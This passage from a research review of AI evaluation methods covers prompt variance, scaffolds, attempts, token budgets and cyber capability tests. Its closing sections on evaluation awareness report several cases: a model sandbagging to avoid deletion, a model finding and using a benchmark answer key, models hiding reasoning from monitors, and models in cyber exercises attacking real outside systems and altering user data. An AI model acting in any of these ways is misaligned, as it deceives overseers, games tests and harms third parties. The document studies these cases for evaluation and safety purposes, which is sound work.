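Comparisons between models can also go wrong because some prompts favor some models. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured this effect in research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Some researchers look for signs of this recognition in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They average the activations on prompts that announce a test, average those on prompts that resemble ordinary use, and subtract one average from the other. The model's score depends on how well the difference separates new prompts of the two kinds.

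Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size. Noël wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text in every prompt. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, size and score were positively correlated for 21 pairs and negatively correlated for 15, with correlations ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Both published results fall within this range, and each research team had chosen its wording independently, which suggests that the disagreement is not just a result of Noël choosing unusually varied prompts.

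To work out what would make the comparison reliable, Noël used the generalizability coefficient $G$. This is the share of observed differences between models that would persist under other conditions of the same kind, from 0 to 1. With $k$ prompts and $n$ blocks of test items,

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mp}}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{res}}{kn}}$$

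Here $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance between models, $\sigma^2_{mp}$ is the interaction between model and prompt, $\sigma^2_{mi}$ is the interaction between model and item, and $\sigma^2_{res}$ is the remaining variance. The formula has no term for a prompt's general effect because that effect cancels out when models are compared.

Differences between models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in the scores. If $\sigma^2_m$ is set to 1, Noël's results imply that $\sigma^2_{mp}$ is about 46 and $\sigma^2_{mi}$ about 3.4. With one prompt and an unlimited number of items, $G$ rises only to $1/(1+46)$, or 0.021. With unlimited prompts and the study's four blocks of items, it rises to $1/(1+3.4/4)$, or 0.54.

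Adding more items doesn't remove a prompt's effect on the comparison between models, because every item uses the same prompt. If the prompt favors one model over another by ten points, that gap remains even in an average over a million items. A different prompt may favor the other model, so averaging over many prompts lets these advantages cancel.

Noël estimates that a comparison needs about nine prompts to reach a $G$ of 0.80, a conventional standard, but only if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest. In Noël's own data, the models differed so little that no number of prompts would have reached 0.80 with the same items. Noël also tried 12 ways of filling in details that published descriptions leave out, such as which layers of the model to include. These choices accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance in that analysis, more than any other single source.

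These effect sizes don't carry over directly to capability tests. $G$ depends on how much the models differ, and four small models from one family may hardly differ in evaluation awareness. A comparison between a model that can barely hack and one that writes complete exploits would be far more reliable with the same number of prompts. Four models also give only a rough estimate of the variance between models. When Noël repeated the analysis on two other model families, $G$ ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. In all three, though, the model-prompt interaction was larger than the model-item interaction.

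### Dividing the error by its source

An evaluator who wants a precise score for one model needs to know which parts of the test contribute most to the error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the error among items, prompts, repeated runs and the AI judges that score the answers. Leaving out two terms for temperature, the variance of an average over $N$ items, $V$ prompts, $M$ judges and $R$ repeats is

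$$\frac{\sigma^2_i}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_p}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_j}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ip}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{ij}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{pj}}{VM} + \frac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{NVM} + \frac{\sigma^2_\rho}{NVMR}$$

The first three terms cover items, prompts and judges, and the next three cover interactions between pairs of them. The term $\sigma^2_\varepsilon$ covers more complicated interactions, and $\sigma^2_\rho$ is the chance variation between repeats. An evaluator runs a small pilot with several prompts and judges to estimate these variances, then uses the formula to predict the error of larger designs.

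Messing estimated the shares for AILuminate, in which judges decide whether a model's responses are safe, and for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. MMLU has an answer key and needs no judge, so the corresponding terms describe differences between the tested models.

| Source of error in the average | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20.8% within hazard categories | 79.9% |
| Judge (AILuminate) or tested model (MMLU) | 43.8% | 6.7% |
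| Interaction of item with judge or model | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| Prompt | Under 0.5%, plus 12.4% for its interaction with the judge | 2.7% including interactions |

Variation between repeats contributed almost nothing to the error in AILuminate. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much and reduce the standard error by only about 5 percent more.

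The MMLU estimate measures something different from the figure reported by Romanou and colleagues, who attribute more than half of the variance on the same benchmark to changes in the prompt. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance of single right-or-wrong answers, so every answer that changes adds to the prompt's share. Their figure also includes the effects of typos and damaged words, as well as chance, because they ran each version only once. Messing uses four carefully matched prompts and divides the variance of an average over 200 questions, where changes in opposite directions cancel. MMLU scores can therefore be stable even though many individual answers change.

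Confidence intervals that ignore the variance from prompts and judges can become less trustworthy as data accumulate, as in the simulated animal studies. Messing had AI judges compare pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With one judge and one prompt, the coverage of a nominal 95 percent interval fell to 78 percent at 2,000 comparisons. Intervals that included this variance kept a coverage of at least 95 percent. Messing also counts an agent's scaffold as part of its prompt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working at a command line, the published intervals overlapped for all but four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. After Messing added the interaction between model and scaffold, they overlapped for all 16.

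The formula also helps evaluators decide how to allocate a fixed budget. For MMLU, the plan Messing derived from the pilot added questions first, then prompts once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as that plan. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, so its evaluators run out of items immediately. If they replaced some of their repeats with runs under new prompts, the total number of runs would stay the same, and so would the last term in the formula, while the other terms that include $V$ would shrink. An estimate of average performance would be no less precise, but the evaluators would know less about each individual prompt.

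A score from the best prompt needs a further correction that an average across prompts does not. Messing calculates how much a developer can raise its reported score by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the top result, and the same calculation applies to prompts. If nine prompts are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be 3 points too high. The evaluator can remove this bias by running the top-scoring prompt again and reporting only the new result.

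### Rewordings that leave the task unchanged

The small share due to prompts on MMLU depends on which prompts are included. Messing dropped a fifth prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to it ran too long and broke off before giving an answer. If Messing had kept this prompt and scored those responses as wrong, the share due to prompts would have been 70 percent instead of 2.7 percent.

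Messing excluded it under a rule that a reworded prompt must keep the same task or grading criteria, inserted benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. All versions then measure the same construct, the ability the test is supposed to measure. Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended answers breaks this rule, so an evaluator should study it as a separate factor. In the counting experiment, moving the question after the list is allowed, but filling the list with 70 percent mangoes changes the task.

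Romanou and colleagues use a looser rule. They allow any change that preserves the right answer and the information needed to find it. An AI judge checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts also checked the riskiest kinds. All the crucial information remained in 99.8 percent of the judged cases. Such checks are worthwhile because automatic paraphrasing makes mistakes. Mizrahi and colleagues had people check paraphrases written by GPT-3.5, and about 10 percent were invalid in one benchmark and 16 percent in another.

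None of these researchers tested a dangerous capability, so applying their rules to one is reasoning by analogy. In ExploitBench, an evaluator could rephrase the general instructions or put the patch before the description of the flaw. Leaving out the patch would make the task harder, and adding a hint about the memory layout would make it easier, so neither would be a rewording. The message telling the model to keep trying changes how much effort it makes, so it belongs with the other conditions rather than with the rewordings.

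Some rewordings seem to leave the task unchanged but affect how often a model refuses, or whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Scores then differ partly because the model is more or less willing to do the task, so an evaluator who wants to measure ability has to count refusals separately or test a version of the model without safety training.

Evaluators should apply the rule before they see any scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to call a prompt defective because its score is unusual, and the remaining prompts would then agree because the outliers had been removed. The 2.7 percent applies only to evaluators who have already caught their mistakes, and excluding a faulty prompt doesn't mean that such faults are rare in practice.

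## Agent software, attempts and token budgets in capability tests

Unlike rewording the prompt, changing the scaffold gives a model different means of doing the same task. The number of attempts and the token budget determine how much work the model can do. These settings can change current models' scores by tens of points, and for some settings an evaluator knows in advance whether a change will raise or lower the score.

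### Three scaffolds on the same questions

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on GAIA to isolate the effect of the scaffold. GAIA's questions require a model to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each question with every combination of model and scaffold.

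The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, a planner breaks the task into parts, an actor carries them out, and a rater reviews progress and can ask for revisions. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out in a fresh conversation.

The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. A fault in Anthropic's web-fetching service cut short many of the Claude runs, mostly under the two scaffolds with a planner, so the gap on the harder questions depends on how those runs are counted.

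| Model | Easier questions, failed runs left out | Harder questions, failed runs left out | Harder questions, failed runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that the scaffold would matter less for more capable models. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap between scaffolds, answering 84 percent correctly with the planner-actor-rater scaffold and 56 percent with ReAct. Evaluators therefore can't count on the scaffold mattering less as models improve.

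The 28-point gap for Opus is probably too large. Leaving out the failed runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, but questions that send a model to many web pages may be harder than average. Counting all the failed runs as wrong gives a gap of 14 points, so the true gap is probably between the two. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a full web browser instead of web search and no text editor, so some of the gap may come from the tools and not from how the scaffold organizes the work. The gap between the best and worst of three scores can never be negative, so chance alone would produce a gap of a few points, which makes the figures for GPT-5.5 hard to interpret.

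The two scaffolds with a planner had identical tools, so tools can't explain the differences between their scores. Gemini answered 86.0 percent of the harder questions with planner-then-executor and 75.2 percent with planner-actor-rater. But on the easier questions, Haiku scored 22.6 percent with planner-then-executor, far below its score with either of the other scaffolds.

A better scaffold needn't cost more. Gemini scored highest on the harder questions, at 86.0 percent, and also cost the least, at $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with the planner-actor-rater scaffold cost $1.20, or $0.97 without the failed runs. ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 and 6.4 for the other two scaffolds, and recovered from errors less often. All the models ran with their reasoning modes off, so these gaps may differ in size in current evaluations of frontier models.

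### Commercial coding agents and plain loops

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot. Epoch considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up such a benchmark.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found a much smaller effect. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Skeptics had suspected that METR's general-purpose scaffolds held the models back, since Anthropic and OpenAI have worked hard on their own coding agents. METR therefore tested Claude Opus 4.5 with both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 with both Codex and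 METR's own scaffold, Triframe. Triframe has the model propose several actions at each step, rate them and carry out the best.

To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR randomly resampled its data many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of these samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent, so Triframe, the general scaffold, was probably a little better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. One likely reason is that people normally use the commercial products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, even though there was no user to respond.

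The two findings are compatible. Epoch reports the largest differences, which a single weak scaffold can produce, while METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found modest differences in success, of 0 to 8 points for the same model, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. This only affects cost if the token budget is generous, but under a tight budget the less efficient scaffold would run out of tokens first and make the model look less capable.

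Starace also cites two results that show limits to the scaffold's effect. In a large study of safety benchmarks, scaffold effects were small when the answer format stayed the same. In a comparison of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, the ranking of models was stable, although their absolute scores were hard to predict. A stable ranking helps someone choose between models, but it is much less useful for evaluating a dangerous capability, because the developer has to decide whether one model's absolute score has crossed a threshold.

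### One attempt or a hundred

If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$ = 2 percent, the chance of at least one success is 2 percent in one attempt, 18.3 percent in ten and 86.7 percent in a hundred. A model that looks nearly harmless in a single attempt could therefore be very useful to someone who can make a hundred.

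However, attempts are rarely independent, because they share a prompt, a scaffold and the model's knowledge. An average success rate of 2 percent per attempt over 100 tasks can result from quite different patterns, as in these invented cases.

| Pattern behind the 2 percent | Tasks solved with 1 attempt | With 10 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 2% chance | 2.0% | 18.3% | 86.7% |
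| Ten tasks have a 20% chance, the rest none | 2.0% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Two tasks always succeed, the rest never | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The first row is the most favorable. The expression $1-(1-p)^k$ rises more slowly as $p$ grows, so any variation in $p$ between tasks lowers its average. Putting an average success rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, unless someone deliberately varies the attempts. Evaluators should run the attempts and count the successes.

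An evaluation that allows only a few attempts can miss a capability the model has. If a model has a 2 percent chance of succeeding at a task, five attempts will all fail about 90 percent of the time. The evaluator would need 149 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. Five failures on an important task are therefore weak evidence about what a persistent attacker could do.

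More attempts help only someone who can tell which one worked. An attacker who runs an exploit usually finds out at once, but a novice following a flawed laboratory protocol may not learn of the mistake for weeks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the lower figure overstates the benefit to a user who can't tell which answer is right, because it counts a question as solved if any submitted answer was correct. An evaluator who allows many attempts on a biology test and checks them against an answer key may therefore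 be crediting the model with correct answers that a real user couldn't identify.

Temperature affects how much repeated attempts differ. Epoch found default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 in popular testing software. When it ran an open OpenAI model on 198 hard science questions with several prompts and temperatures, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. With so few questions, chance could explain that range. In the government institutes' joint cyber tests, high temperatures worsened one model's performance and hardly affected the other's.

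The best temperature for a single attempt may not be the best for a hundred. Near zero, a model tends to repeat itself, so further attempts add little. A higher temperature adds variety but can make each attempt worse. If it lowered the chance of success per attempt from 2 percent to 1.2, a proportional loss about as large as the one in the joint tests, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds would fall from 18.3 percent to 11.4. To make up for that, the extra variety would have to let the model solve tasks it otherwise never solves. An evaluator interested in repeated attempts therefore has to compare temperatures by success over many attempts.

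An evaluator can also spend the same token budget on one long attempt or on several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten that each had a tenth of the tokens. Splitting raised success from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66 to 72 percent on Terminal-Bench. Newer models gained less from splitting. On a small set of advanced mathematics problems, three of the newest models did better with one long attempt.

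### Success against the token budget

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to set low token limits, because models tended to lose track of long tasks and extra tokens mostly added cost. In the joint cyber tests, doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. This had changed by March 2026, when AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI and the security company Irregular had each run private hacking tasks with very high limits. When a conversation grew too long for the model to process at once, AISI's scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could continue.

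AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, tests more models on more benchmarks. It defines a model's cyber time horizon as the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time, a stricter threshold than METR's. The table combines these results with AISI's tests on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

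| Tokens per attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | Time horizon of the best models about 2 hours |
| 10 to 50 million | About 8% of AISI's tasks solved only in this range |
| 30 million | Smallest budget with which any tested model completed The Last Ones |
| 50 million | Time horizon of the best models about 14 hours |
| 100 million | Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average |

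The rise from 2 to 14 hours took 20 times as many tokens, or about 57 percent more hours for each doubling of the budget. The 14-hour figure is rough. In an earlier analysis of the trend, AISI warned that its estimates of long horizons relied on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

Success rates grow roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5 percent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold that matters for a risk assessment. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds about 5.4 points. A developer who saw only the 5 percent result could not tell that the model was so close to the threshold.

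Many short attempts can't always replace a long one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the chance of success $p$ would have been zero or close to it, and when $p$ is zero, the formula for repeated attempts gives zero for any number of attempts $k$. AISI found that tasks that take a person longer also require more tokens, so a low limit first cuts off the longest tasks, which are often the most worrying.

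Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A fixed token limit therefore understates the newest models' capabilities most and makes progress look slower. AISI's trend for the best models of the past year is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, the time horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and every 67 to 91 days at the lower.

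McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on AISI's 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Their test for improvement is easy to pass, because it only requires the success rate to rise by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of tokens. With five attempts per task, two additional successes among the 355 attempts during that doubling are enough. So none of the curves had gone completely flat, but some of the models may have had little left to gain.

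Such curves take little extra work to produce. The evaluator runs each attempt once with a high token limit, records when it succeeds, and then works out which attempts would have succeeded under a lower limit. This may slightly understate performance at low limits, because a model that knew it had few tokens might have hurried or chosen a simpler approach.

Outside hacking, the gains from larger token budgets vary widely. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators typically use with much larger ones, which added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and on the mathematics problems, but only 1.3 on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on a software benchmark whose usual budget was already large. Extra tokens made almost no difference on a set of medical questions. AISI thinks tokens help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit.

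AISI's most recent cyber test shows how quickly a hard test can become too easy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run (23 in total). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for its predecessor. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so the success rate could be lower for models starting fully outside the network. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caution that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have changed that.

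### Searching for the strongest setting

The mouse researchers varied conditions such as nesting material, time of day and breeder. None of these has a correct value, and the researchers wanted results that would hold across all of them, so averaging over several made sense. This reasoning doesn't apply to an evaluator concerned with misuse, because a misuser would pick the best set-up available.

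A larger budget of tokens or attempts can't put a misuser at a disadvantage, because they can stop early, and a hundred attempts include the first ten. The evaluator can therefore set the budget as high as the imagined misuser could afford, or raise it until the model stops solving new tasks, without searching for the best value. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" using the second approach. The mean of 2 hours and 14 hours is 8 hours, which describes neither a hurried attacker nor a patient one, so averaging over budgets would make no sense.

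Evaluators don't know the best scaffold and temperature in advance, but they can search for them. Gemini scored 86, 75 and about 69 percent on the harder GAIA questions with three different scaffolds, an average of about 77 percent. If a developer had decided to add safeguards at 80 percent, the average would not have triggered them, even though anyone who tried all three scaffolds on a few practice questions could have found the one that reached 86. Starace also cites an older result on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the problems with little elicitation and 62 percent with a lot.

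Epoch likewise considers one standard scaffold sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best models can do. AISI kept its token limit at 2.5 million for years so that it could compare models over time. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same token budgets across a wide range, which serves both purposes because the resulting performance curve includes both the old limit and the new one.

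Money is a more natural upper limit for a search than tokens, because the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, a network attack test with 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI's runs limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so if a task had a 2 percent chance of success per run, each success would cost about $500, which many criminals could afford.

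This cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because short attempts rarely succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests setting the budget at the lowest point. That budget suits an attacker who picks whichever targets are cheapest. But a government that wants to enter one particular network may keep spending long past that point, so an evaluator who wants to rule out a capability can't safely stop there.

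### A tuned setup can be local too

The set-up an evaluator finds by searching may be the best only for the model and tasks used in the search. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. If Starace had settled on planner-then-executor because Gemini did so well with it, Haiku would have been given the scaffold with which it did worst on the easier questions. Würbel's objection to standardized mouse experiments applies here too, because the tuned result may be precise but hold only under the conditions of the search.

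The best scaffold also differs between tasks for the same model. When failed runs were counted as wrong, ReAct was Opus's best scaffold on the easier GAIA questions and its worst on the harder ones. The result on the easier questions is weak, because Opus's three scaffolds were within 3 points of each other when failed runs were excluded. But the other scaffolds did better than ReAct on the harder questions whether failed runs were counted or excluded. An evaluator who tuned on easy questions to save money would therefore have had little reason to keep comparing scaffolds.

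Extra tokens don't necessarily lead a model to abandon a poor approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) followed agents trying to improve another AI model's benchmark scores. On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, about 14 million additional tokens raised the score by only one problem, because the agents kept refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one. A flat curve can therefore mean that the model has reached its limit or that it is stuck on a poor approach, and only a different prompt or scaffold can show which. McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold throughout and say that some of their flat curves may be due to it.

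If the grader doesn't stop a run at the first success, a larger budget may not raise the score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks from the joint tests, rose with spending, though very unevenly. On a benchmark in which agents investigate attacks as defenders, more expensive runs didn't necessarily score higher, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at a lower cost than some of its rivals. An evaluator who raised the budget there because it had helped on hacking tasks would gain little.

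Averaging across set-ups still does not give a better estimate of the worst case. If the tuned set-up is only a local optimum, it makes the model look weaker than it is, and averaging in even weaker set-ups would increase the error. The remedy is to search more widely, using scaffolds that organize the work differently and practice tasks that resemble the difficult part of the test.

Wider searches make it harder to compare models. Epoch warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks fitting it to the benchmark, and evaluators may also put more effort into some models than others. According to Starace, METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and did less for the others. An evaluator can reduce the problem by trying the same list of scaffolds on each model with the same amount of tuning, then reporting the best scaffold's result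 on tasks that weren't used to choose it. Even then, a list that suits last year's models may contain nothing that suits the next one.

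## Models that recognize a test

An evaluator can list a test's prompt, scaffold and token budget and vary each of them. A model may also respond to the fact that someone is testing it, which no such list includes. Noël tried to measure evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition of this fact.

The mouse researchers didn't have to deal with subjects that recognize a test. A mouse on the plus maze reacts to the light, the height and the person who carried it there, but it doesn't work out that a researcher is measuring its anxiety. The researchers also wanted their results to hold in other laboratories' experiments, whereas evaluators of AI models want to know how a model will behave outside tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, its results can be the same in every test and still differ from its behavior in real use.

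### How often models suspect a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-release tests of recent models. In 96 percent of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

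Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports a lower figure, 43 percent, for a narrower measure: the share of behavioral audit transcripts in which awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or higher indicating such a connection, as cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The figures for three earlier Claude models ranged from 32 to 36 percent. OpenAI also reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

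The table also includes figures for older Claude models from two other sources. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's tests of Opus 4.6, and *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several results that Anthropic published.

| Setting | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, AISI's tests | Tests that the model correctly identified | 80% |
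| Opus 4.6, AISI's tests | Interactions in which it disclosed its awareness | 2.3% |
| Opus 4.7, one alignment test | Transcripts in which it voiced awareness | About 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Problems with internal signs of recognition | About 26% |
| A test of destructive coding | Cases with internal signs of recognition | About 16% |
| Real conversations with Claude | Conversations with internal signs of recognition | Under 1% |
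| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audit | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, AISI's test | Runs in which it considered the possibility | 96% |

These shares can't be compared directly. A model that flagged a possible test in every conversation, including real ones, would reach 100 percent on the last measure even if it couldn't distinguish tests from real use. The figures for internal signs are more informative because they include real conversations for comparison. But programming problems also differ from ordinary chats in ways unrelated to testing, and those differences could affect the figures.

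Measuring test awareness only by what models write can be badly misleading. Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80 percent of tests, up from 72 percent for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. An evaluator who relied on these disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling. Recent models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, 凤凰网科技 reports, and OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning once they know they are being monitored. Internal measures avoid this problem, but Noël found that they depend heavily on the prompts used.

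### Suspicion and changed behavior

A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently, so researchers have to vary that suspicion to find out whether it affects behavior. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this in their work on scheming. A model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Their training against scheming had reduced covert actions but also made models more aware of their situation. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing the test.

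High awareness of being tested can leave evaluators unsure what a clean result means. According to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but the model voiced so much suspicion that Apollo didn't think further tests would provide much evidence. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo puts the rate of awareness at 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for later experimental models. For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that the 43 percent figure doesn't show the direction or size of the effect. A choice shaped by awareness could be safer or more reckless than the one the model would otherwise have made.

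The examples so far mostly concern what a model tends to do. A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and the model usually recognizes that it is being tested. In ExploitBench, for instance, the grader is one of the model's tools. Recognizing the test can't give a model a skill it lacks, but it can distort the score in three ways.

A model that recognizes a test may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, warns that a sandbagging model could reach the public without the safeguards its real abilities require.

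Recognizing a test can also raise a model's score. On BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. A model that believes its target is simulated may also be more willing to attack. An evaluator measuring the model's strongest performance may welcome that willingness, but one evaluating its conduct would have to ask whether it would also attack a real target.

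### Cyber tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models treated real systems as part of a test. Evaluators usually worry instead that a model will recognize a test. All four incidents occurred in exercises in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and the same outside partner had built all the environments.

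A misconfiguration had left these environments connected to the internet, although the evaluators believed they had no connection and the prompts described them that way. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

| Model | What it made of its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Kept describing the internet as simulated | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed |
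| Internal research model | Investigated and decided that it had found a replica of the internet | Broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognized a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | Recognized a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Downloaded and altered user data |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Treated outside machines as part of the exercise | Broke into an outside system after failing to abort the task |

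To test whether Mythos 5 could have recognized that it was dealing with real systems, Anthropic showed fresh instances of the model each output from the run separately. These instances judged 79 percent of the outputs to be from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled new evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. The corresponding figures for the research model were 66 and 31 percent, but they cover only the period when it was deciding whether the internet was real.

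Some of this gap may be reasonable. The fresh instances hadn't seen the prompt, and a model that trusts its instructions has reason to explain away evidence against them. But the prompt can't explain why Mythos 5's answers changed during the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, up to about 88 percent of its answers acknowledged the possibility. Within 200 actions the share fell to about 15 percent, and it later dropped to nearly zero, although the model kept seeing signs that the internet was real.

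Changing what the model said did not necessarily change its behavior. At one decision point, Anthropic added evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead in about 45 percent of replays both with and without the added evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet reliably kept it from continuing by the same route.

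Opus 4.7 responded more to limits on its access than to evidence that the company was real. It interacted with the real company's system in about 69 percent of replays, and in about 67 percent when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was years old. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 percent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. A model may therefore identify a system as real and still act as it would in an exercise, because it treats that system as within the exercise's scope.

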